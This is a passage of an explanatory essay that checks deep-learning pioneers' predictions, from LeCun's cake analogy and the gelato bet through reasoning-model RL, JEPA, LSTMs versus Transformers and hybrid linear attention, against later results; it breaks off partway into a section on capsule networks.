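| Cherry: reinforcement learning | One reward number, once in a while | A few bits for some examples |
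| Icing: supervised learning | A category or a few numbers | 10 to 10,000 bits per example |
| Sponge: unsupervised learning | Any hidden part of the input from the visible part | Millions of bits per example |

The figure for the sponge is easy to check. A colour video frame of 256 by 256 pixels takes about 1.6 million bits to store, so a network that predicts the next frame receives that many bits of correction.

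LeCun's reason for wanting so many bits came from Hinton, whom he quoted on a slide. The brain has about 10^14 connections and a life lasts about 10^9 seconds, so setting all the connections takes about 10^5 constraints per second, and only the senses supply information that fast. Sutskever's parameter counting starts from the same premise but reaches the opposite conclusion about labels. AlexNet is evidence against both arguments, because its labels carried only about 0.2 bits per parameter.

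Counting bits also ignores their quality, and LeCun warned on the same slides that the millions of bits were "unreliable". Most of a video frame is detail that nobody could predict and that hardly matters, such as the exact pattern of leaves on a tree. Text has much less of this detail. A model with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens gets at most 16 bits from each token, which is in the icing range. But text is plentiful, and GPT-3's training text carried up to about 27 bits for each parameter.

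In February 2019 LeCun relabelled the sponge in his cake analogy from "unsupervised" to "self-supervised" learning. According to Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019), he told a chip conference in San Francisco that the next AI revolution would "not be supervised or purely reinforced". He used the new label with the old bit counts in LeCun (2019), his slides for a lecture at the Institute for Advanced Study that October. The change excluded methods such as clustering from the claim, but it did not rescue a failing forecast, since he had already defined unsupervised learning in 2016 as predicting any part of what one perceives from the rest.

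### The gelato bet

Computer vision researchers had their own wager on the same question. In 2014 Alexei Efros and Jitendra Malik, both at Berkeley, disagreed about why a new program called R-CNN was so good at object detection, which means finding the objects in a photograph and drawing a box around each. Malik had helped to build R-CNN. Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2014) reported in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* that it scored 53.3 per cent on the PASCAL VOC 2012 test, more than 30 per cent better in relative terms than the previous best. They pre-trained the network on ImageNet's labels, then fine-tuned it on the much smaller VOC collection.

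Efros was surprised that ImageNet's labels helped with VOC detection, because the two datasets' labels were so different. He wondered whether the labels mattered or just the extra pictures. *The Revolution Will Not Be Supervised!* (Efros, 2023) reprints the terms of his bet with Malik, dated 23 September 2014. Malik would buy Efros a gelato if, by the first day of autumn 2015, a method could match or beat R-CNN on VOC detection without any extra human annotations.

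Efros lost the bet. Four papers on self-supervised learning from images appeared at a major vision conference in late 2015, but none of their methods matched labelled pre-training. Efros credits the bet with starting that line of work.

Labelled pre-training kept its lead until late 2019. He, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*, then introduced a method called MoCo. It makes two altered copies of a photograph, by cropping it at random and changing its colours, and turns each copy into a list of 128 numbers. The training rewards the network when the lists for two copies of the same photograph are similar and those for different photographs are not. If q is the list for one copy, k₊ the list for its partner and the other kᵢ the lists for up to 65,536 other photographs, the loss is

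L = −log [ exp(q·k₊/τ) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ/τ) ]

Here q·k measures similarity, τ is a constant, and the sum includes k₊. The network that produces the k lists changes slowly. After each step, each of its parameters is set to 99.9 per cent of its old value plus 0.1 per cent of the matching parameter in the network that produces q. When He's team copied the parameters across in full, training failed.

On VOC 2007, the same detector scored 74.4 when it started from a network trained on ImageNet labels and 74.9 when it started from MoCo, which was trained on the same photographs without labels. On a stricter measure that accepts only closely fitting boxes, the scores were 42.7 and 50.1. Four earlier label-free methods had scored 3.7 to 9.1 points below their labelled counterparts on the first measure. MoCo beat labelled pre-training on seven tasks but did worse on one, labelling every pixel of the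 VOC images.

Two other papers from that winter reported similar results. *Data-Efficient Image Recognition with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2019) reports 76.6 per cent on VOC 2007 for pretraining without labels, against 74.7 with labels, although the two networks had different designs. *Self-Supervised Learning of Pretext-Invariant Representations* (2019) reports that pretraining without labels scored higher on the stricter measures. Efros was therefore right that networks could learn from unlabelled pictures, but his prediction was four years too early.

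People were still involved in the process. Efros has argued that choosing which alterations to make to a photograph is itself a kind of supervision, because a person decides that colour and position do not matter. Kaiming He's team also trained MoCo on about a billion Instagram photographs, which they had collected through 1,500 hashtags related to ImageNet's categories.

### Next-word prediction

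Language models fulfilled the larger forecast, but by a different route from the one LeCun was working on. In January 2017 he wanted machines to learn by predicting video. A video can continue in many ways, and a network trained to minimise its average error will predict a blurry average of them. LeCun's answer was adversarial training, in which a second network learns to tell the first network's predictions from real video. This pushes the first network to produce one sharp, plausible future. He called this "the key to predicting under uncertainty", but admitted that his group was far from a complete solution.

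Text doesn't have this problem because the number of tokens is limited, so a network can give every possible next token its own probability and never needs to average "cat" with "carpet". Kaiming He and colleagues gave nearly the same reason for the slower progress in vision. Words already form a list of separate units, whereas images are continuous and are not designed for communication.

An experiment of this kind changed Sutskever's mind. For *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a recurrent network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. One of its units tracked whether a review was favourable, though no one had labelled the reviews as good or bad, and a simple classifier built on the network's units set a record on a standard test of sentiment. OpenAI, where Sutskever led research, released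 its first GPT in 2018 and GPT-3 in 2020. He had once found unsupervised learning incomprehensible, but the company's work proved the other three founders right. The Next Web (2021) describes a joint paper in which Bengio, Hinton and LeCun named Transformers, which can learn from text without labels, as one of the field's promising advances.

Researchers have since applied next-word prediction to images, LeCun's own field. Efros told a 2023 workshop that the best label-free method for images, which trains a model to fill in hidden patches of a picture, did not seem to improve with scale. His group then converted 1.68 billion images into 420 billion tokens and trained a model to predict the next token, as language models do.

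Labels survived as a small part of training, as LeCun had predicted. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI turned GPT-3 into an assistant that follows instructions. Pre-training had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute (one is a day's work for a machine that performs 10^15 operations a second). Learning from answers written by people took 4.9, and reinforcement learning from people's preferences took 60. Pre-training therefore accounted for 98 per cent of the compute, but reinforcement learning used twelve times as much as supervised learning, whereas LeCun had expected it to be the smaller of the two.

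### The cherry grows

LeCun's 2016 slide compared reinforcement learning to the cherry on a cake. According to Synced, researchers at DeepMind responded with a picture of a cake covered in cherries, and Pieter Abbeel of Berkeley showed that picture in his own talk a year later. LeCun had complained that rewards are rare, and Abbeel replied that a clever method can extract a reward signal from every attempt, including failures.

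Reasoning models seem to vindicate Abbeel. They are language models that work through a problem at length in writing before they answer, and they learn to do this mainly through reinforcement learning. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published the clearest account of the method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek began with a model pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens and gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a program could check.

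1. The model writes several complete answers, with working.
2. A program gives each answer a reward r for being correct and for using the required format.
3. Each answer receives a score A = (r − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r), computed over the answers to that problem.
4. The training makes every token in an answer with a positive score slightly more likely and every token in an answer with a negative score slightly less likely, with a limit on the size of the change.

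If one answer in four is right, it scores 1.73 and each of the others scores −0.58. No person shows the model how to reason, and the reward does not depend on the quality of its working. During training the answers grew longer, and the model began to check its work and try other approaches. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

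That version, R1-Zero, mixed languages and was hard to read. For the released R1, DeepSeek first trained the model on a small set of readable worked solutions, then used reinforcement learning, supervised training on about 800,000 filtered examples, and more reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on the same competition. Its training therefore also used labelled examples again, though the model had generated most of them.

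All this took little compute. DeepSeek reported using 147,000 GPU-hours for R1, roughly 5 per cent of the about 2.8 million used for the underlying model. Later developers used far more. In July 2025 xAI announced that it had run reinforcement learning for Grok 4 "at pretraining scale". If the cake measures compute, then by 2025 reinforcement learning, the cherry, was about as big as pretraining, the sponge, for at least one company. If it measures contribution to recent progress, the cherry may be larger still, as the comparison between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.5 suggested.

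LeCun's claim was about information, though, and by that measure it has held up well. Toby Ord estimated in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) that reinforcement learning gives a model between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than pre-training does, because a long attempt at a problem yields at most about one bit, which records whether the answer was right. Such sparse feedback can work only because the model already contains most of what it needs. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), Yiping Wang and colleagues raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 36.0 to 73.6 per cent by training it on a single problem. One problem cannot teach much mathematics, so the training must have drawn out skills the model had already gained in pre-training.

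The analogy wrongly suggested that the part with the fewest bits is unimportant. LeCun also wrote on his 2017 slides that reinforcement learning without a model of the world works in games but "doesn't really work in the real world". Mathematics and programming fall between games and the real world. A computer can easily check the answers, as it can in games, but people pay for the results.

LeCun has not conceded the point. In lectures during 2025 he advised researchers to abandon reinforcement learning in favour of planning, in which a system predicts the results of its possible actions and picks the best one. He said they should use rewards only to correct the system when its predictions fail. He regards reasoning models as an inefficient form of planning because they search through strings of tokens instead of abstract ideas.

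### Why LeCun calls language models a dead end

That objection is part of a larger one. LeCun left Meta in late 2025 after about twelve years and became executive chairman of a start-up, AMI Labs, which has raised $1.03 billion according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). At a conference in July 2026 he again called large language models a dead end, according to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026). He accepts that they are useful but claims that no amount of text prediction will lead to human-level intelligence. He has two main arguments.

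In early 2024 LeCun updated Hinton's calculation about the senses. He estimated that a large language model trains on about 10^13 tokens, or 2 × 10^13 bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, with two million optic nerve fibres each carrying about ten bytes a second, which comes to about 10^15 bytes. The child has taken in about fifty times as much data, almost none of it text. An obvious objection is that most of those bytes are repetitive, since a room looks much the same from one second to the next. LeCun answers that self-supervised learning needs repetition, because a network could not predict anything from data without it. Another objection is that children born blind also grow up with common sense.

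The other argument concerns errors. A language model produces one token at a time and cannot take any back. If each token has a probability e of leaving the set of acceptable answers, and the errors are independent, the chance that an answer of n tokens is still acceptable is

P = (1 − e)^n

With e at one in a thousand and n at 10,000, P is about one in 22,000. LeCun has presented this in talks since 2023 as a flaw that can't be fixed within the current design. Reasoning models are the strongest evidence against it. They write thousands of tokens before answering, and by this formula their accuracy should fall as the working gets longer, but R1-Zero became more accurate as its answers grew. The independence assumption fails because a model can notice and correct a wrong line, so the final answer can still be right after an error partway through.

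LeCun also told the podcaster Lex Fridman in January 2022 that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table, because everyone knows this but no text explains it. GPT-4 handled such questions easily about a year later, as the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner pointed out in *Situational Awareness* (2024). Evidently, either people had written down more about the physical world than LeCun supposed, or a model can infer such facts from what they did write.

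### Predicting representations

LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It keeps the sponge of the cake, learning by predicting hidden parts of the input, and discards the attempt to predict every detail. Suppose x is the visible part of a video and y is the hidden part, such as the next moment. One network, the encoder, turns x into a list of numbers that summarises it, called a representation, and a second encoder does the same for y. A third network, the predictor, tries to get from one summary to the other:

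loss = ‖ Pred(Enc(x), z) − Enc′(y) ‖²

The extra input z specifies what to predict, or what action a robot is about to take. Because the system never has to reproduce details such as the leaves on a tree, the encoder can leave them out of its representation. Several futures that differ only in such details can then share one representation, which avoids the blur that troubled LeCun in 2017. According to Leiphone's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲* (2026), he dismissed predicting pixels as the wrong problem at a vision conference in September 2026. His programme no longer includes adversarial training.

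The equation has a trivial solution in which the encoders produce the same numbers for every input. The prediction is then always perfect, but the network has learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. MoCo avoids it by pushing the representations of different photographs apart, an idea that goes back to a network LeCun worked on in 1993. By 2023 he had lost faith in that approach because he thought it scaled badly, as he explained in RSIP Vision's *ICCV Daily 2023* (2023). He preferred methods that do not need contrasting examples. Some of them let the second encoder follow the first slowly, as in MoCo, and others add a penalty that forces the representations to spread out.

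For *V-JEPA 2* (2025), Mahmoud Assran, LeCun and colleagues at Meta trained a JEPA on more than a million hours of video and then on under 62 hours of robot recordings. It then controlled robot arms in laboratories that were not in its training data, picking up and placing unfamiliar objects with success rates between about 65 and 80 per cent.

*LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) reports the most detailed 2026 result. Earlier JEPAs for robots learned to see first and to act later, while LeWAM learns both together by predicting the next representation and learning to generate suitable actions. It avoids collapse by forcing the representations into an evenly spread, bell-shaped distribution. To plan, it generates several possible actions, predicts what each would lead to and picks the best. Compared with earlier JEPAs, it raised success from 28.6 to 89.7 per cent on tasks that involve a lot of contact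 with objects and from 10.9 to 46.2 per cent on long tasks, and it planned 32.3 times faster. When the task was to imitate demonstrations, however, it was only competitive with established methods.

Other evidence from the same camp is mixed. Tech Times reported that preprints from LeCun's circle in late May 2026 gave mathematical support for JEPA's training target but also showed that current models remain brittle. Leiphone's *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺* (2026) reports that Pascale Fung of AMI Labs argued at ICML in July that JEPA has a structural advantage over world models that generate images. Neither mathematical support nor a structural argument can show that JEPA will overtake language models in practice.

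Language models have been useful even in the physical world, where LeCun's case should be strongest. Triggs (2026), in *What if the next AI breakthrough isn't a better chatbot?*, draws the usual contrast that chatbots can write code and build small apps but reliable physical action is a different matter. But for *RT-2* (2023), Anthony Brohan and colleagues at Google DeepMind took a model trained on text and images from the web and taught it to write robot movements as strings of tokens. In situations its robot data had not covered, it succeeded 62 per cent of the time, against 32 per cent for a predecessor without the web training. That improvement is hard to reconcile with the idea that such training leads nowhere.

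RT-2 also shows why the dispute may never be fully settled. Like today's leading chatbots, it learned from pictures as well as text. LeCun could call that a partial move toward his view, while the chatbots' makers could say that token prediction has proved able to learn about the physical world. The fairest test is his own deadline. In January 2025 he said at Davos that the current kind of language model had perhaps three to five years left, after which nobody sensible would use one as the central part of an AI system. If the leading systems still rest on token prediction at the start of 2030, his prediction will have been wrong, whatever JEPA has achieved in robotics.

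| Bet | Direction | Method | Timing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning is impossible without a large labelled dataset (Sutskever, 2015) | Wrong | Wrong | None given | Failed |
| Progress in unsupervised learning will bring an explosion of applications (Sutskever, 2015) | Right | None given | None given | Held |
| Unsupervised learning will become far more important (LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, 2015) | Right | None given | "Longer term" | Held |
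| A label-free method will match R-CNN on detection (Efros, 2014) | Right | None given | Four years late | Held in part |
| Machines will learn from raw images, video and text (LeCun, 2016–17) | Right | Wrong about adversarial video prediction | Right for text, slower for images and video | Held in part |
| Reinforcement learning is only the cherry (LeCun, 2016) | Right about information, wrong about importance | Not applicable | None given | Held in part |
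| No language model will learn that an object moves with its table (LeCun, 2022) | Wrong | Wrong | None given | Failed |
| Text prediction is a dead end, and models should predict representations (LeCun, 2025–26) | Against him so far | Promising in robotics | 2028 to 2030 | Open |

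## Were recurrent networks the right bet for language?

The translation system Sutskever presented in December 2014 already relied on token prediction, which LeCun now calls a dead end. In *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014) wanted to remove a restriction on deep networks, which needed inputs and outputs of a fixed size. Sentences vary in length, and a French translation rarely has as many words as its English original. They used a long short-term memory network (LSTM) to generate the translation one word at a time. Later systems kept this way of generating text but replaced the LSTM.

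### From English to 8,000 numbers to French

At each step t, a recurrent network calculates a new state h, which is a list of numbers, from the current word x and the previous state:

h_t = update(x_t, h_{t−1})

In a simple recurrent network the influence of early words tends to shrink at every step until almost nothing is left. Sepp Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published the LSTM in 1997 to prevent this. It keeps a second list of numbers, the cell c, and changes it mainly by addition. In its usual form:

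c_t = f_t · c_{t−1} + i_t · g_t

Here g_t is the new information, and the gates f_t and i_t are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network calculates at each step. When f_t is 1 and i_t is 0, the cell passes its contents to the next step unchanged.

The translation system used two LSTMs, each with four layers:

1. The first LSTM reads the English sentence in reverse order.
2. Its final state, 8,000 numbers in all, is the only thing the system keeps from the English.
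3. The second LSTM starts from those numbers and gives each of 80,000 French words a probability of coming first.
4. The system picks a word, feeds it back in and calculates probabilities for the next one, until it picks a marker that ends the sentence.

The team trained it on 12 million sentence pairs, which took about ten days on eight GPUs, and tested it on the English-to-French task of a 2014 translation competition. They measured the results with BLEU, a score out of 100 that depends on how many short runs of words a translation shares with a human one. Five of the networks working together, each with 384 million parameters, scored 34.81, compared with 33.30 for a phrase-based system, which assembled translations from statistics about short phrases.

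The victory was narrow. A single network scored 30.59, below the phrase-based system, and the best competition entry scored 37.0. The single network had scored 25.9 before it was made to read the English backwards, which helped because it brought the first English words close to the first French ones. The need for this trick suggested that even the LSTM had trouble carrying information over a distance.

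### The bet on predicting the next word

In his December 2024 talk, Sutskever said the central idea had been that an autoregressive model, which predicts each token (a piece of a sequence) from those before it, will capture the correct distribution over whole sequences if it predicts the next token well enough. He acknowledged that his was not the first such network. Bengio's group had trained one to predict the next word more than a decade earlier. But Sutskever thought his was the first whose builders believed that good enough training would get them whatever they wanted.

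Part of the claim is a theorem. Let P be the true distribution over texts and Q the model's. The standard measure of the gap between them, the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, splits exactly into gaps at each word:

D(P‖Q) = Σ_t E[ D(P_t ‖ Q_t) ]

P_t and Q_t are the true and predicted probabilities of word t given the words before it, and E is an average over texts. If every next-word prediction is right, the predicted distribution over whole texts is right too.

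The risk was that a model accurate "well enough" on each token could still be far off over a long text, because the gaps add up. A model that is off by 0.001 nats per token is off by 10 nats over 10,000 tokens, which makes a typical text about 22,000 times less likely under the model than it should be. LeCun's objection about accumulating errors uses the same arithmetic. But a user needs only one good text, and a model can get the exact probabilities wrong while still giving nearly all of the total probability to good texts.

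One narrow success in translation was weak evidence for such a general claim. GPT-3 and its successors were much stronger evidence because they learned to translate, summarise and write programs mainly by predicting the next token. Reinforcement learning later changed which texts the models tend to produce, but they still write one token at a time, so the bet on autoregressive models held up.

### The bottleneck

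The system had to squeeze every English sentence, whether it had five words or fifty, into the same 8,000 numbers. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, conjectured in the same month that a fixed-length vector was a bottleneck. They kept a separate list of numbers, h_j, for every English word j, and let the network choose among them again for each French word i:

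e_ij = a(s_{i−1}, h_j)

α_ij = exp(e_ij) / Σₖ exp(e_ik)

c_i = Σⱼ α_ij h_j

Here s_{i−1} is the state of the French-writing network, and a is a small network that scores how relevant each English word is to the next French word. The second line turns the scores into weights that add up to one. The third uses them to take a weighted average, c_i, from which the system predicts the French word. This method is called attention. For example, to translate "the man" as "l'homme", the network needs information from "man" to choose between "le", "la" and "l'", and the weights let it use both English words at once.

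One long test sentence defined a doctor's right to admit patients "based on his status as a health care worker". About halfway through the sentence, the French translation by the network without attention departed from the meaning, and it said the decision depended on "son état de santé", his state of health. On the full test, that network had a BLEU score of 17.82. The network with attention scored 26.75, and 28.45 after longer training.

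Those figures did not settle the matter in 2014. Sutskever's single LSTM had scored higher, at 30.59, and his team reported no difficulty with long sentences. But his network was much larger, and its French vocabulary had 80,000 words, compared with 30,000 for Bahdanau's model. A larger vocabulary helps because missing words lower a translation's BLEU score. On sentences with only known words, Bahdanau's model scored 36.15 and the phrase-based system 35.63. Google's 2016 translation system used LSTMs with attention, so Bengio's side of the argument won within two years.

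### Why the Transformer displaced the LSTM

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrent network and kept the attention. In their design, the Transformer, every position in a text produces a query q, a key k and a value v, each of them a list of numbers. Stacked into tables Q, K and V, these give

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The softmax turns scores into weights, as it did in Bahdanau's formulas, and d is the length of each query and key. Dividing by the square root of d keeps the scores from growing so large that the gradient almost vanishes.

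The Transformer's main advantage over recurrent networks was faster training. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that a recurrent network must calculate its states in order, each from the one before, so extra chips cannot speed up the sequence. A Transformer doesn't have this constraint in training, when the text is already known. It can learn to predict all the words at once, while a mask hides the later words from each position. It loses this advantage when it writes new text, which it still does one token at a time.

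On the English-to-French test, the Transformer scored 41.8 after three and a half days on eight GPUs. It trained on three times as many sentences as Sutskever's system, so its design alone does not explain the seven-point gain. Google's LSTM system with attention, a fairer comparison, scored 39.92 and needed about six times as much computation as the Transformer.

Transformers also made better use of long texts than LSTMs did. When Kaplan's team at OpenAI compared the two in 2020, LSTMs predicted words near the start of a passage as well as Transformers, but fell behind later in the passage. A bigger LSTM would therefore have been slow to train and still worse than a Transformer at using a long text, and the LSTM failed as a lasting way to build language models.

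In 2024 Sutskever described it to a younger audience as a ResNet rotated by 90 degrees. A ResNet is the type of very deep network with which Kaiming He's team won ImageNet in 2015. Each of its blocks adds a correction to what it receives:

x_{l+1} = x_l + F(x_l)

The ResNet's update has the same form as the LSTM's cell update with the gates removed. The LSTM's running sum passes along the sentence from word to word, and the ResNet's passes up the network from layer to layer. Both let the gradient travel back through many steps without fading. Since the LSTM came 18 years earlier, it would be fairer to call the ResNet a rotated LSTM. The same kind of addition survived in the Transformer, where Vaswani and colleagues put it around every sublayer. The LSTM itself lost out because it needs more steps for a longer text, whereas a ResNet has the same number of steps for every input.

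### What the founders expected in 2015

Language itself was a good bet. *Brief Summary of the Panel Discussion at DL Workshop @ICML 2015* reports that Bengio said language processing could be the next big thing, though deep learning had not yet revolutionised it, and that LeCun and Hassabis both picked question answering and dialogue. ChatGPT, which answers questions in dialogue, was released seven years later.

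In their *Nature* review that May, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton expected deep learning to have a large impact on language understanding over the next few years. They also expected systems that used recurrent networks to understand sentences or whole documents to become much better once they learned to attend selectively to one part at a time. Google's 2016 translator, a recurrent network with attention, fit that prediction. After 2017, the large gains came from attention without recurrence, so the founders were right about the timing and the importance of attention but wrong to expect recurrent networks to remain the basis of these systems.

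Sutskever also thought the Neural Turing Machine was a very important step. In *Neural Turing Machines*, Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014) gave a network an external memory, just as a computer has memory separate from its processor. The network read from this memory by taking a weighted average over all its locations, much as Bahdanau's network did over English words, and wrote to it by partly erasing locations and adding new content. Every operation was differentiable, so gradient descent could train the system, which learned to copy, sort and recall items from examples alone.

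Zaremba and Sutskever (2015), in *Reinforcement Learning Neural Turing Machines*, called the Neural Turing Machine, a network with an external memory, "more expressive than all previously considered models". That was wrong in theory, because Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag had proved in the 1990s that an ordinary recurrent network with unlimited precision can compute anything a Turing machine can. The practical question was whether an external memory made algorithms easier to learn, and language models later succeeded without one.

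The same paper made a better forecast when it argued that a model could gain new abilities through interfaces to the outside world, such as a database, a search engine or a theorem verifier. It used reinforcement learning to train a network to operate simple interfaces, though the experiments covered only toy problems on tapes. Chatbots now search the web, run programs and check proofs, and developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning to train them to do so. The verdict on the Neural Turing Machine is therefore "held in part", because its design disappeared but networks that work through external tools became central.

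### The return of the fixed-size state

Schmidhuber's 2015 prediction that recurrent algorithms would become "even more important" looked plainly wrong for about eight years. Then, as inputs grew longer, the computation and memory that attention requires began to matter. Vaswani's team had been translating single sentences, but some models now accept a million tokens. A Transformer compares every pair of positions, so ten times the text takes a hundred times the work. It must also store a key and a value for every past token, so its memory use grows with the text.

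Linear attention avoids both costs by dropping the softmax. The output at position t is then Σ (q_t · k_j) v_j over all tokens j up to t, which rearranges into S_t q_t, where

S_t = S_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ

S is a fixed-size table, and the model is a recurrent network because it calculates each new version of S from the old one and the latest token. But because S is a running sum, a computer can add up separate stretches of text in parallel and combine the results, so training does not have to proceed word by word as it did with the LSTM.

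A plain sum becomes cluttered with old material. The delta rule first removes whatever the table already holds under a key, and then writes the new value:

S_t = S_{t−1} + (v_t − S_{t−1}k_t) k_tᵀ

Imanol Schlag, Kazuki Irie and Schmidhuber proposed this rule for linear attention in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021). Later versions add gates that control how much of the old table is kept, as f_t does in the LSTM.

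Several developers now mix such layers with ordinary attention. *Joint KV-Cache and Recurrent-State Quantization in Hybrid Linear-Attention LLMs* (2026) lists Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Moonshot's Kimi Linear, which use three delta-rule layers for every layer of ordinary attention. Falcon-H1 and Nvidia's Nemotron use Mamba-2, a state-space model that also carries a fixed-size state forward by a linear update. The largest example is Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka counts 69 delta-rule layers out of 93. Moonshot kept all 69 in K3.1 Pro, released in November. K3 scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index of ability, and the leader at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

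The main gains are in speed and memory. Moonshot reported in 2025 that Kimi Linear generated text up to six times as fast as a full-attention model at a million tokens. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) estimates that K3 needs about 24 gibibytes of memory for a text of that length, compared with about 2.5 tebibytes if every layer used full attention. This hundredfold saving depends on assumed layer sizes, and recurrence accounts for only a small part of it. Cutting the number of layers with a growing cache from 93 to 24 reduces memory by a factor of 3.9. The remaining factor of about 28 must come from compressing the cache in those 24 layers.

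All of these systems still use attention, and a rough calculation suggests why. With one table of 128 by 128 numbers for each of the 96 heads in each layer, K3's 69 recurrent layers hold about 109 million numbers. Over a million tokens, that is 109 numbers per token, whereas Sutskever's 8,000 numbers gave about 320 per word of an average training sentence, so the old bottleneck is back and tighter than before. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) recommends three to six linear layers for each full one to match a Transformer's recall. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, went back to regular attention in 2025. According to Raschka's *Beyond Standard LLMs*, the company explained that linear attention handled ordinary prompts but was inaccurate in reasoning and long conversations.

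Hybrids are roughly as good as Transformers. Ai2's *Which tokens does a hybrid model predict better?* (2026), which compares the research institute's own hybrid and Transformer of the same size, reports that hybrids can match or beat Transformers on standard benchmarks. Hybrids seem to be better at keeping track of who or what a text is about, and Transformers at copying exact phrases.

Schmidhuber's prediction therefore held in part. Recurrent layers do more computation in a large 2026 model than they did in any model in 2015, but they run alongside attention layers, which need more resources. Schmidhuber expected brain-like hardware to favour recurrence, whereas developers returned to it to save memory on existing hardware.

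### The Frankle–Rush wager

In 2022, Jonathan Frankle, then at Harvard, bet Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech that a "Transformer-like model" would still have the best results on most language benchmarks at the start of 2027. Rush said on the CS224U podcast (*Podcast episode*, 2022) that an early state-space model called S4 had prompted the bet, and that he wanted to believe a small laboratory could still invent something radically new. He already expected to lose. Training a very large model takes years of planning, so he thought developers would avoid risky designs, and chip makers would then build hardware to suit Transformers, making them even harder to replace.

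Forecasters agreed with Frankle but differed widely in confidence. Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art* (2024) stood at 90 per cent with 16 forecasters and had reached 98 per cent with 19 by November 2025, when the question still had more than a year to run. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, where people trade with play money, stood at 56 per cent in August 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. The Brier penalty would be 0.0004 for the 98 per cent forecast and 0.13 for the 64 per cent forecast if Frankle wins, and 0.96 and 0.41 if Rush wins.

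Doubt about the wording may explain some of the difference, because the proposition does not define "Transformer-like". One trader on Manifold asked whether hybrids count. Another reported Rush's view that a mixture of experts, a model that sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, counts as a Transformer if the experts are Transformers. Nobody reported his view on hybrids.

In early December 2026, with less than four weeks left, Frankle is very likely to win. If a hybrid such as K3 counts as Transformer-like, Rush has almost no chance of winning. If it does not, he still needs such models to lead on most benchmarks, and K3 trailed the best closed models when it appeared. His remaining chance is that those closed models are mostly recurrent, which outsiders cannot rule out because the developers have not published the designs.

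| Bet | Direction | Method | Timing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next token well enough captures the right distribution (Sutskever, 2014) | Right | Right | None given | Held |
| The LSTM is the way to build such a model (Sutskever, 2014) | Not applicable | Overtaken in 2017 | None given | Failed |
| A fixed-length vector is a bottleneck, and attention removes it (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) | Right | Right | None given | Held |
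| Question answering and dialogue are the next big things (LeCun and Hassabis, 2015) | Right | None given | None given | Held |
| Recurrent networks with attention will read documents much better (LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, 2015) | Right | Right about attention, wrong about recurrence | Right: within a few years | Held in part |
| Recurrent algorithms will become even more important (Schmidhuber, 2015) | Wrong until about 2023, partly right since | Wrong about the hardware reason | None given | Held in part |
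| The Neural Turing Machine is a very important step (Sutskever, 2015) | Right about networks using external tools | Wrong about the design | None given | Held in part |
| A Transformer-like model will still lead (Frankle, 2022) | Very likely right | Depends on whether hybrids count | 1 January 2027 | Open |

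## Did designs copied from the brain, and the founders' other inventions, last?

The translation systems of 2014 used the LSTM and attention to solve the engineering problem of handling sentences of any length. Hinton's boldest proposals in the same years came from his ideas about the brain. He thought image networks handled space wrongly, and he doubted that brains learn by backpropagation, which he had helped make famous.

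### Pooling

A convolutional network, the type that won ImageNet in 2012, slides small feature detectors across a picture and maps where each feature occurs. Max-pooling then divides each map into small regions and keeps only the strongest response in each. With two-by-two regions, it keeps one number in four and discards that number's position within the region.

In a question session on Reddit in late 2014, Hinton called pooling "a big mistake" and said "the fact that it works so well is a disaster", according to KDnuggets' *Geoffrey Hinton talks about Deep Learning, Google and Everything* (2014). KDnuggets' *Geoff Hinton AMA* (2014) explains that he objected to the loss of spatial information. A network that pools repeatedly may detect two eyes, a nose and a mouth without being able to tell whether they form a face.

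Networks turned out not to need pooling, though Hinton had a different replacement in mind. Within weeks, Jost Tobias Springenberg and colleagues showed in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) that a network could move its detectors two positions at a time instead, with no loss of accuracy on several tests. The Vision Transformer of 2020 cuts a picture into patches, tags each patch with its position and uses attention to compare them, with no pooling between layers.

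### How a capsule network works

An ordinary unit in a neural network outputs one number. Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, grouped units into capsules, each of which outputs a list of numbers, or vector. The length of the vector is the probability that some object or part is present, and its direction describes properties such as position, size and tilt. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, a "squashing" function shrinks the capsule's total input s:

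v = (‖s‖² / (1 + ‖s‖²)) · (s / ‖s‖)

An input of length 0.1 shrinks to about 0.01, and one of length 10 shrinks to 0.99.

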